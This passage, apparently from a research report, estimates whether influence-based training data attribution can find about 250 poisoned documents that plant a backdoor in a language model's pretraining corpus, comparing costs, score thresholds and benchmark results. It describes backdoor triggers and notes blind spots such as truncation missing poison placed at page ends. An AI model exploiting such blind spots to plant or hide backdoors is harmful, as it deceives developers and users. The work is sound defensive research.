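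The team tested the method on 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 3.8 million for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus. They measured accuracy with a version of the tail-patch test that trains the model on all the top results together, so their scores aren't comparable with TrackStar's.

| Model and method | Storage (GiB) | Time for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score |
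|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, LoGRA | 1,639 | 782 seconds | 0.55 |
| Olmo 3, LoRIF, smaller | 81 | 36 seconds | 0.50 |
| Olmo 3, LoRIF, larger | 647 | 470 seconds | 0.99 |
| Apertus, LoGRA | 1,815 | 1,088 seconds | 0.18 |
| Apertus, LoRIF, smaller | 334 | 223 seconds | 0.26 |
| Apertus, LoRIF, larger | 1,335 | 844 seconds | 0.39 |

Scaled up to 15 billion documents (and converted from GiB, which are about 7% larger than gigabytes), LoGRA's index for Olmo 3 would take about 12 petabytes. *LoRIF*'s would take about 590 terabytes, which takes 1.6 hours to read at 100 gigabytes per second. That is about 20 times smaller than LoGRA's index and about six times smaller than TrackStar's 3.6 petabytes. The larger setting, which nearly doubled the score, would need about 4.7 petabytes.

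The paper acknowledges that the method is untested at pretraining scale and that building the index still requires the gradient pass. On Olmo 3, that pass took about 68 hours with either method, while *LoRIF* saved at most 12 or 13 minutes per batch of queries. For an investigator tracing one backdoor with a few batches, the smaller index saves storage but little computing time.

To save time, the team also cut off every example at 1,024 tokens for Olmo 3 and 512 for Apertus. A search for poison that did this could miss a comment planted under a long article, because comments usually come at the end of a page and text after the cut is never scored. Splitting long pages into pieces would avoid this, but the developer would then have to process all the text.

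### Shortlisting by text search

A text search can greatly reduce the gradient pass by choosing which documents to score. If the trigger is a phrase that also appears in 1.5 million clean documents, computing gradients for only the matches takes

6 × 8 billion × 1.5 billion tokens = 7.2 × 10^19 operations

which is a ten-thousandth of the full pass, or about two days on one H200. The stored gradients would take up about 360 gigabytes.

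The search can't find anything that the shortlist leaves out. If every poisoned document contains the trigger and the investigator knows its exact wording, a shortlist of documents containing the trigger will include them all. A shortlist based on the model's output is less reliable. Chang and colleagues found that 38% of TrackStar's top passages didn't contain even part of the name the model gave as its answer, so a search for that name would have missed them. A shortlist based on the secret prompt would also miss the indirect poison that Bouaziz and colleagues tested.

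A smaller pool can also make the ranking more accurate. Chang and colleagues tested an older gradient method, TRAK, on finding sentences that state a given fact. On a scale where 1 means a correct sentence always ranks first, TRAK scored 0.401 when the pool for each query contained 300 wrong sentences, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

But documents on a shortlist are harder to tell apart than randomly chosen ones, because they all contain the trigger phrase. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, adding documents that copied the form of the query without answering it reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's.

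In one test with these lookalike documents and 50 true documents per fact, their two changes to the scoring raised recall from 1%, with a plain dot product of gradients, to 100%. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 30% alone, and replacing the ordinary loss with the negative log-odds raised it to 35% alone. An investigator with a shortlist should therefore score individual tokens, which takes much less compute for 1.5 million documents than for 15 billion.

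### Scoring with a smaller model

If the trigger is unknown or has no fixed wording, the investigator may have to score the whole corpus. Taking the gradients from a smaller model saves computing power, but this works only if training data affects small and large models in similar ways. To test this, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of different sizes on ten collections of text in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They checked whether the collections that gave a small model a low loss on a test also gave a 760-million-parameter model a low loss.

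The losses of a 57-million-parameter model mostly correlated well with those of the large model, which used 175 times as much computing power. A 40-million-parameter model, which used 370 times less computing power than the large one, was a poor predictor on two of the six tests. In a related experiment on image classifiers, computing influence scores with a model 1,000 times smaller reduced a measure of their accuracy from 0.21 to 0.19.

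*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) also reports that attribution with a smaller model remains effective if its design is similar to the large model's, and that even a model with random parameters produces scores with meaningful patterns. An untrained model has learned nothing from the corpus, so its scores can only reflect features of the text. Some of the agreement between the small and large models may therefore come from resemblance between documents rather than from what the large model learned.

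These savings would be smaller in a search for poison, because Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry trained their small models on much less text. A 57-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter sees about 1.1 billion tokens. A random sample of that size from the example corpus has about a 2% chance of containing any of the 250 poisoned documents. The small model would have to train on the entire corpus to learn the backdoor.

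The model must also be large enough to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted theirs in models as small as 600 million parameters. Training a model of that size on the example corpus takes 5.4 × 10^22 operations, and scoring the documents takes the same number. The total, about 1.1 × 10^23, is about a seventh of the operations needed for a gradient pass with the existing 8-billion-parameter model.

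Recall could fall if the small model learns the backdoor weakly or differently. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the 600-million-parameter agent took the planted action far less often than the 4-billion-parameter one. An investigator should check that the trigger works on the small model before relying on its scores. Matlin and colleagues describe some encouraging evidence from work on toxic language, where tokens selected with a 160-million-parameter model also reduced toxicity in models of up to 1 billion parameters. But they point out that a classifier that needs little compute might do as well once the compute used to find those tokens is included.

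### Training an encoder to imitate influence

Another option is to compute influence for a small sample and train a different kind of model to predict the rest. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) did this with an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers. The smallest encoder has 68 million parameters and produces 512 numbers per text.

They first computed gradients from the large model for a set of training examples and a set of queries, and measured the angle between each pair of gradients. They then trained the encoder so that the angles between the lists of numbers it produces matched those between the gradients. They gave extra weight to the most influential examples, since those are the ones an investigator wants to find. Once the encoder is trained, scoring a new document takes one pass through it and no gradients.

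The encoder was 35 times faster than a gradient method on the 4-billion-parameter model it imitated, and 18 times faster than the same method on a 1.7-billion-parameter substitute. If the encoder reduced computation 35-fold on the example corpus, the pass would take about 2 × 10^22 operations. The index would occupy about 31 terabytes at four bytes per number, and reading it would take five minutes.

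In a test on tracing facts in a 1-billion-parameter model, the encoder's recall among the top 50 results was 46%, compared with 50% for the best gradient method and 35% for BM25. It also came close to the best gradient method at finding 66 toxic examples among 10,000. Both tests used very small pools, and their results may be a poor guide to performance on a whole corpus, since TRAK's performance collapsed when the pool grew from 300 to 19.6 million sentences.

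A backdoor would probably be much harder for the encoder to detect. Kachler and colleagues report that the encoder performs significantly worse on text unlike its training data. A trigger is likely to be unlike that data because its special meaning exists only in the poisoned model. The encoder could learn that meaning if its sample included some poisoned documents, but a random sample of 1 million documents from the example corpus has less than a 2% chance of containing one. An investigator who already had a few poisoned documents could add them to the sample and use the encoder to look for more.

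### Compared with a text index

Text indexes take far less computing to build. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) built a suffix array, the kind of index behind OLMoTrace, for 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one server without AI processors. The index takes up 7 bytes per token and can count the occurrences of a string in less than 20 milliseconds on average. Indexing the example corpus the same way would take about three weeks and 105 terabytes.

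*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces storage further with an index that also compresses the text. It stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and computes the others during searches as needed. The index is 44% of the size of the original text, but searches are slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds to count a short string and a few seconds to retrieve a document. One server indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days. At The Pile's 3.4 bytes per token, the example corpus would be about 52 terabytes and would take about eight weeks to index.

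The table compares the totals for the example corpus, assuming that disks can read stored scores at 100 gigabytes per second.

| Method | Work to build the index | Storage | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar, 8-billion-parameter model | 7.2 × 10^23 operations | 3.6 petabytes | 10 hours |
| LoRIF, smaller setting, 7-billion-parameter model | 6.3 × 10^23 operations | 590 terabytes | 1.6 hours |
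| Influcoder | about 2 × 10^22 operations | 31 terabytes | 5 minutes |
| Gradients for a shortlist of 1.5 million documents | 7.2 × 10^19 operations | 360 gigabytes | 4 seconds |
| Infini-gram | 3 weeks on one server | 105 terabytes | under a second |
| Infini-gram mini | 8 weeks on one server | 23 terabytes | a few seconds |

Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte of text, would take one server 1,200 days, or 1,500 servers 19 hours. An investigator could therefore search the full crawl as well as the filtered corpus, and might find poisoned pages that the filters removed but that help identify the attacker.

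Screening also takes less computation than a full influence search. A perplexity filter predicts each token without computing gradients, so a 1-billion-parameter model could score the example corpus in 2 × 1 billion × 15 trillion, or 3 × 10^22, operations. The computation needed to examine the model first doesn't depend on the size of the corpus until the developer has a trigger to search for.

### Compared with a frontier training run

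The largest developers have enough compute for a gradient pass with an 8-billion-parameter model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released this year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that includes training after pretraining. The research group Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess of 10^27 for Anthropic's Mythos.

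| Training run | Operations | Cost of the 8-billion-parameter gradient pass as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 0.7% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 0.14% |
| Mythos, by an outside guess | 10^27 | 0.07% |

But these shares apply only when a smaller model is used in place of the one under investigation. Scoring every document with the developer's own model takes about as much compute as pretraining did, whatever the model's size. If pretraining on the example corpus took 10^26 operations, scoring it would take about the same number. Removing the poisoned documents and retraining the model would take that much again, so a developer would have good reason to try a text search, a shortlist or a smaller model first.

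## Whether a few hundred documents stand out

Suppose a developer has run the full gradient pass and has an influence score for every document in the example corpus. The scores only help if the 250 poisoned documents rank near the top, because a small team can read a few hundred documents, or perhaps a few thousand, but not millions.

### How high a poisoned document must score

A cutoff that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents flags 15 million of them. To keep that number to 250 or fewer, it can wrongly flag no more than one clean document in 60 million.

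If clean scores follow a normal distribution, about 0.1% of them are more than 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and a fraction of 1.7 × 10^(−8) are more than 5.5 above it.

Poisoned scores vary too. If they have the same spread as clean scores and average 5.5, half of them fall below the cutoff. The average must be about 5.8 for a recall of 60%, which would leave 100 of the 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, and 6.8 for a recall of 90%.

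Published results fall well short of this. *Follow the Gradient* includes a test on models that started giving harmful answers on all sorts of subjects after fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model. If both sets of scores are bell curves of equal width, d standard deviations apart, then

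share of pairs in the right order = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. This gives a gap of 0.4 standard deviations for Qwen and 1.6 for Mistral.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a similar test with deliberate poison in the fine-tuning data of models that summarise text. The researchers ranked training examples by their average influence on 1,000 clean documents. The top 20% of the ranking contained 87% to 89% of the poison, and the top 10% contained 71% to 73%. Both results correspond to a gap of roughly 2.

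| Test | Gap in standard deviations | Clean documents above a typical poisoned one, out of 15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| *Follow the Gradient*, Qwen | 0.4 | 5 billion |
| *Follow the Gradient*, Mistral | 1.6 | 900 million |
| *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* | about 2 | 340 million |
| Needed for the example corpus | 5.5 | 250 |

The comparison may somewhat understate how well influence scores would work on a web corpus. The secure code closely resembled the insecure code, whereas most web pages have nothing to do with a given backdoor, so the gap between poison and an average page could be much wider. But the pages that most resemble the poison will also rank near the top.

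The task is easier if an investigator needs to find only one poisoned document and can then find the rest by text search. If the poisoned scores vary independently, the highest of 250 will be about 2.8 standard deviations above their average. With a gap of 2, about 12,000 clean documents would rank above that document. With a gap of 3, about 50 would, and one person could read those in a day.

### Why real scores are harder to beat

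These figures all assume that influence scores follow a bell curve, which has very few extreme values. Real scores have more extreme values because relevance to the query isn't the only thing that affects them. Some documents have much larger gradients than others, and some repeat one sentence dozens of times, so that a weak match adds up to a strong one.

Chang and colleagues give an example that would worry anyone tracing a language-switching backdoor. Their model wrongly said that something called "Présent" was in English. One of the three highest-scoring passages in all of C4 was a page that kept repeating a notice about which languages an entry was available in.

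Unit normalisation removes the advantage of large gradients, but it can make short fragments of text stand out instead. When Sindlinger and colleagues traced facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the top ten results were fragments without a proper verb, such as a place name and a date. They attribute this to the normalisation, which gives a single mention more weight when there is little other text around it. The web has many such fragments in captions, menus and listings.

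A small number of odd documents is enough to ruin the calculation. Suppose that 99.9% of the clean scores follow the bell curve and the other 0.1%, or 15 million documents, have scores spread three times as widely. The overall standard deviation rises by less than half a percent, so the developer would see almost no change in it. But 5.5 standard deviations is now only 1.8 for the odd group, and 3.3% of that group lies above it:

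15,000,000 × 0.033 ≈ 500,000 documents

instead of 250. To get back to 250, the developer would have to raise the cutoff to 12.4 standard deviations. The real shape of the tail is unknown, and a small sample can't reveal it. In a sample of 5 million clean documents, the expected number above a cutoff that only one in 60 million exceeds is 0.08.

### What happens as candidates multiply

TRAK's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.401 with 300 wrong sentences per query to 0.001 with all 19.6 million, which shows that a small test can greatly overstate how well a method works. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. A method would score about 0.4 if that sentence always ranked second or third, and 0.001 if it always ranked 1,000th.

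Chang and colleagues think TRAK performs this poorly mainly because it doesn't normalise gradients and because it uses a different function from the ordinary loss, with a correction for each example instead of each token. These weaknesses show less among 300 candidates, which include few outliers, than among 19.6 million, where some outliers always score higher than the right answer.

More accurate methods lose less accuracy as the corpus grows. TrackStar's score fell from 0.365 on the 19.6 million sentences to 0.338 on the 365 million passages of C4, while a version without its Hessian approximation fell from 0.300 to 0.252. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, since C4 often has many passages stating a given fact, and a method only has to find one. Still, neither score collapsed when the number of candidates grew 18-fold, and the example corpus is only another 41 times larger than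 C4.

### CATT and the cost of redundancy

These tests used facts that appear in an unknown number of documents in unknown places. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to find out why attribution fails. In it, they control how many documents contain each fact and what else is in the pool.

They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on facts that it could not have learned anywhere else. In one task, each fact is about an invented function that always returns the same invented value. The function's name and the value are new tokens added to the model's vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents, each about 140 words long, in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and test files. The queries ask for the function's output in wording that the documents never use.

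In the other task, each fact is a rule for sorting one kind of object, such as luggage or fruit, into one of two queues. One property decides the queue and three others make no difference. A document lists eight worked cases and then states the rule. The queries describe new objects in new words, so the model can't answer them without having learned the rule.

The main experiments used 50 facts and varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, with three training runs for each setting. For a fact with N documents, the score is the share of those documents that appear in the top N results. Random ranking would score 2% at every N.

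| Method | Function task, 1 document per fact | Function task, 50 documents per fact |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | about 90% | below 10% |
| EK-FAC | 70% | 45% |
| Other gradient methods | below 35% | below 35% |

No gradient method scored above 32% on the sorting rules. Adding one-line lookalikes, which copied the wording of the queries but described other functions, reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero at every N.

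Adding documents per fact also enlarges the pool, from 50 to 2,500 documents in the main experiments, so either the redundancy or the pool size could explain the decline. Yu and colleagues separated the two by increasing the number of facts instead, which enlarges the pool without giving any fact more documents. This affected the results less, so redundancy seems to cause most of the decline.

### Dilution and the log-odds correction

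Yu and colleagues blame these failures on dilution, the averaging of a few informative tokens with many irrelevant ones. Suppose every token in a 1,000-token document adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ten planted tokens each add another 5. The planted tokens raise the document's average by

10 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.05

while the noise in that average is 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. The document is only 1.6 standard deviations above a clean one. If the score instead averages only the ten highest tokens, a clean document gets about 2.7, give or take 0.15, and the poisoned one gets about 5. The gap is now about 15 standard deviations.

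Dilution alone doesn't explain why redundancy hurts, because a document contains as much irrelevant text when it is the only one about its fact as when there are 50. The likelier reason is that the model becomes more certain of a fact as it sees more documents about it, and the ordinary loss gives little weight to tokens the model is certain of. Let p be the probability of the correct token. The gradient of any function of p is the function's derivative times the gradient of p, so

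gradient of −ln p = −(1/p) × gradient of p

gradient of −ln(p/(1 − p)) = −(1/p + 1/(1 − p)) × gradient of p = −1/(p(1 − p)) × gradient of p

The ordinary loss gives a token a gradient 1 − p times as large as the negative log-odds would, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token. A planted token with a probability of 0.999 therefore keeps a thousandth of its gradient, while an ordinary word with a probability of 0.3 keeps 70%, a share 700 times as large. Using the log-odds removes this factor. Yu and colleagues prove that the corrected gradient, taken with respect to the model's raw output scores, has a length between 1 and √2 however confident the model is.

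Combining this correction with keeping only the highest-scoring tokens raised recall by between 35 percentage points (TrackStar, the smallest gain) and 72 (a plain dot product of gradients, the largest). With the ten highest-scoring tokens per document, three methods became nearly perfect on the function task, including the version with lookalikes. The sorting rules remained harder and needed more tokens, probably because their evidence is spread over more words.

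Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens in each document carries a risk at web scale that can't be seen in a pool of a few thousand documents. It also selects the oddest tokens in every clean document, and the example corpus has 15 trillion tokens. If token scores have heavy tails, the top ten tokens in a strange but harmless page could score higher than any token in a poisoned one.

### Two hundred and fifty documents with one effect

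A set of 250 poisoned documents that all teach one backdoor is five times as redundant as anything in CATT. How much this matters probably depends on the planted behaviour. If the behaviour is a fixed command, the model can learn to predict every token of it with near certainty, and the gradients of the ordinary loss on those tokens will then be close to zero, leaving little evidence of the poisoning. If the behaviour is to output random gibberish, the gradients should stay large, because no amount of training makes random tokens predictable.

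The language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted is somewhere in between. Once a text has switched to German, any model would predict more German, so the most informative part of a poisoned document may be the first word or two after the switch, and averaging over 1,000 tokens would hide their effect.

Redundancy also makes each document look unimportant by itself. The usual method estimates a group's influence by adding up the influence of each member, which ignores how the members overlap. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for every pair in the group. Across six combinations of dataset and model, this predicted the effect of removing a whole group substantially better than earlier influence methods. The method could help to confirm a suspected set of documents but not to find it, because a group of 250 has a manageable 31,125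 pairs, while the example corpus has about 10^20.

The same paper notes that the most influential examples tend to resemble one another. This makes it harder for developers to use influence to choose varied training data, but it helps people searching for poisoned documents, because if one ranks near the top for influence, others are more likely to rank close to it.

### Few rivals and many queries

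Poisoned documents should be easier to find with influence scores when their trigger is rare, because hardly anything else in the corpus could have taught the model to respond to it. For example, if a nonsense phrase makes the model write German, the support for that behavior comes only from the poisoned documents and isn't spread across countless pages, as it is for an ordinary fact about Paris.

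CATT shows that having no rival sources isn't enough to make a document stand out. Each invented function appears only in its own documents, yet most gradient methods missed most of those documents until the researchers changed the scoring. BM25 did well throughout because it could match the function's name. Rarity helps text search directly, but it helps an influence score only if the score gives enough weight to the few tokens where the rare content appears.

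Another hope is to average over many queries. The investigator can put the trigger in 30 different prompts, score the corpus against each, and take the mean. If the gap for one query is d and the noise in a clean document's scores has a correlation of ρ between queries, then after m queries

gap = d / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

If the noise is independent across queries, averaging over 30 of them raises a gap of 1 to 5.5, which is what the bell-curve calculation requires. But a page that scores high against one German answer will tend to score high against the others, so the noise is correlated. With a correlation of only 0.1, the gap after 30 queries is 2.8, and no number of queries can raise it above 3.2. *Follow the Gradient* had already averaged over many harmful answers to get its gaps of 0.4 and 1.6.

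Subtracting a second query without the trigger should remove part of this shared noise. Sindlinger and colleagues found this essential for two of their four grammatical features, but it changed the ranking little for the other two or for facts, so it may not always help an investigator.

### Noise from training

Two training runs on the same data produce different models if the document order or starting parameters differ, and the influence scores change too. *f-INE* (2025) shows that scores shift even when only the order changes. It proposes measuring an example's influence by how easily a statistical test could distinguish the results of training with it from the results of training without it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) similarly measures how removing an example changes the whole range of models that training might produce.

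*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) separates the noise from retraining and the noise from the attribution method itself. Averaging over repeated runs reduces both, but the number of runs can get out of hand. To check the effects of removing just 50 examples from a set of 1,024, the team behind *LoRIF* trained one full model and 50 reduced ones for each of 50 random seeds:

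50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 runs

Nobody will do this with a frontier model, but the problem is less serious for poison than for single examples. An investigator wants to know which documents changed the existing model, rather than what would have happened on average in other runs. Removing one of 250 poisoned documents may have an effect too small to measure, but removing all of them should prevent the backdoor. Retraining a few small models could show that.

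Removing influential examples doesn't always change a model's behaviour much. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most encouraged four models to admit that a question has no known answer, and those that most discouraged it. Deleting or double-weighting 2.5% of the data, chosen by influence, had weak and inconsistent effects that were no better than with random examples and sometimes went the wrong way. But rewriting the answers in the same examples to teach the desired behaviour or its opposite changed the models a lot, and more than rewriting random examples did.

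Luo and colleagues conclude that the scores do find examples that matter, even if they predict the effects of deletion badly. Their result may not apply to backdoors. A model can learn to admit ignorance from many parts of its training data, so deleting some of the sources leaves the others, whereas it can learn a backdoor with a rare trigger only from the poisoned documents. Still, the result suggests that a developer shouldn't treat a high score as proof that deleting the document will fix the model.

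### When methods disagree

Attribution methods from different families often rank documents differently, which suggests that they don't measure the same thing. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compares 12 methods in four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models and shared words. Using seven models fine-tuned on five datasets, it tests how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and those based on embedding models.

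This is a problem for anyone who uses a method that needs little compute to choose candidates for one that needs more, and the paper advises choosing both methods from the same family.

Disagreement could also be useful. If two methods each flag 0.1% of clean documents, and their mistakes are independent, then only one clean document in a million fools both:

15,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 15,000

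A third independent method would leave 15. Requiring all three to agree would lower recall, since three methods that each independently catch 90% of the poisoned documents would all flag only 73% of them. Even so, fewer than 100 of the 250 poisoned documents would remain in the corpus.

Combining the methods assumes that their errors are independent, which may not be true. Low agreement over a whole ranking is weak evidence of independence at the extreme top, where all three methods might wrongly place a page that repeats the trigger's words 50 times. The methods also might not all rank the poison highly. Even so, combining them seems more promising than waiting for one to reach 5.5 standard deviations alone.

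### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to have planted a few hundred documents in a pretraining corpus, trained a model on it, and then ranked the corpus by attribution to see where the planted documents came. Several have done parts of this:

| Study | Text to be traced | Training | Ranked by attribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 100 to 500 poisoned documents | pretraining | no |
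| Sindlinger and colleagues | natural grammar and facts | pretraining | yes, in a sample of sentences |
| Yu and colleagues | invented facts | fine-tuning | yes |
| *DataDignity* | invented encyclopedia articles | continued pretraining | yes |

The models in *DataDignity* (2026) learn invented articles as plain text, the way a model learns web pages. But the articles and their variants make up the entire corpus, so the test can't show whether they would stand out from ordinary pages.

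Sindlinger and colleagues come closest overall. They removed every sentence they could find that supported certain facts and trained a second model on the remaining text. Accuracy on those facts fell by less than four percentage points, from about 20%, because the second model still knew many of them and got some right that the first had missed. Only 52 facts in one corpus and 261 in the other met their condition that the first model knew the fact and the second didn't. Planted text would make a better test because the researchers would know every document that teaches the behaviour.

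Material for the missing test may already exist. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a study of how early training shapes an assistant's values. They added harmless test documents to the training mix, some with backdoor triggers and some describing invented sciences. The full mix contains 60,000 of these documents, or 0.01% of the total, and the largest models trained on about half of the mix. They never ran the poisoning experiments they had planned, but they released the data, the models and intermediate checkpoints. Anyone using these for the missing test would first have to check that the triggers work.

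Suitable software also exists. Bergson, an open-source library from Quirke and colleagues, includes TrackStar and two other leading methods and can store gradients for large datasets. At the speed measured for *LoRIF*, one gradient pass with the 3-billion-parameter model over its 500 billion tokens would take about 6,600 hours on one H200, or about a week on 40. The smallest setup in the 250-document experiments, with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens, would take about 30 hours on one H200.

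A good version of the test would start with that small setup and repeat it at larger sizes, keeping 250 poisoned documents each time:

1. Train one model with the poisoned documents and one without, using several random seeds, and confirm that only the first responds to the trigger.
2. Score every document in the corpus, with and without the trigger in the query. Include BM25 and RepT, the method that Li and colleagues found so effective on fine-tuning sets, as well as the log-odds and top-token changes from CATT.
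3. Report the rank of the first poisoned document, the recall among the top 250, 1,000 and 10,000, and the shape of the clean scores at the extreme top.
4. Repeat with a trigger that has no fixed wording, since a plain text search will win easily if it has one.
5. Remove the highest-ranked documents, retrain, and see whether the backdoor is gone.

At 1,000 tokens per document, the smallest corpus has about 12 million documents and the largest, with 260 billion tokens, has about 260 million. The example corpus is 1,250 times larger than the smallest. If the first poisoned document ranked 10th in the smallest corpus and the same share of clean documents outscored it in the example corpus, it would rank about 12,500th there. The largest run would be a much better guide, because only its corpus has enough clean text to contain even a handful of the one-in-60-million outliers that would compete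 with the poison at web scale.
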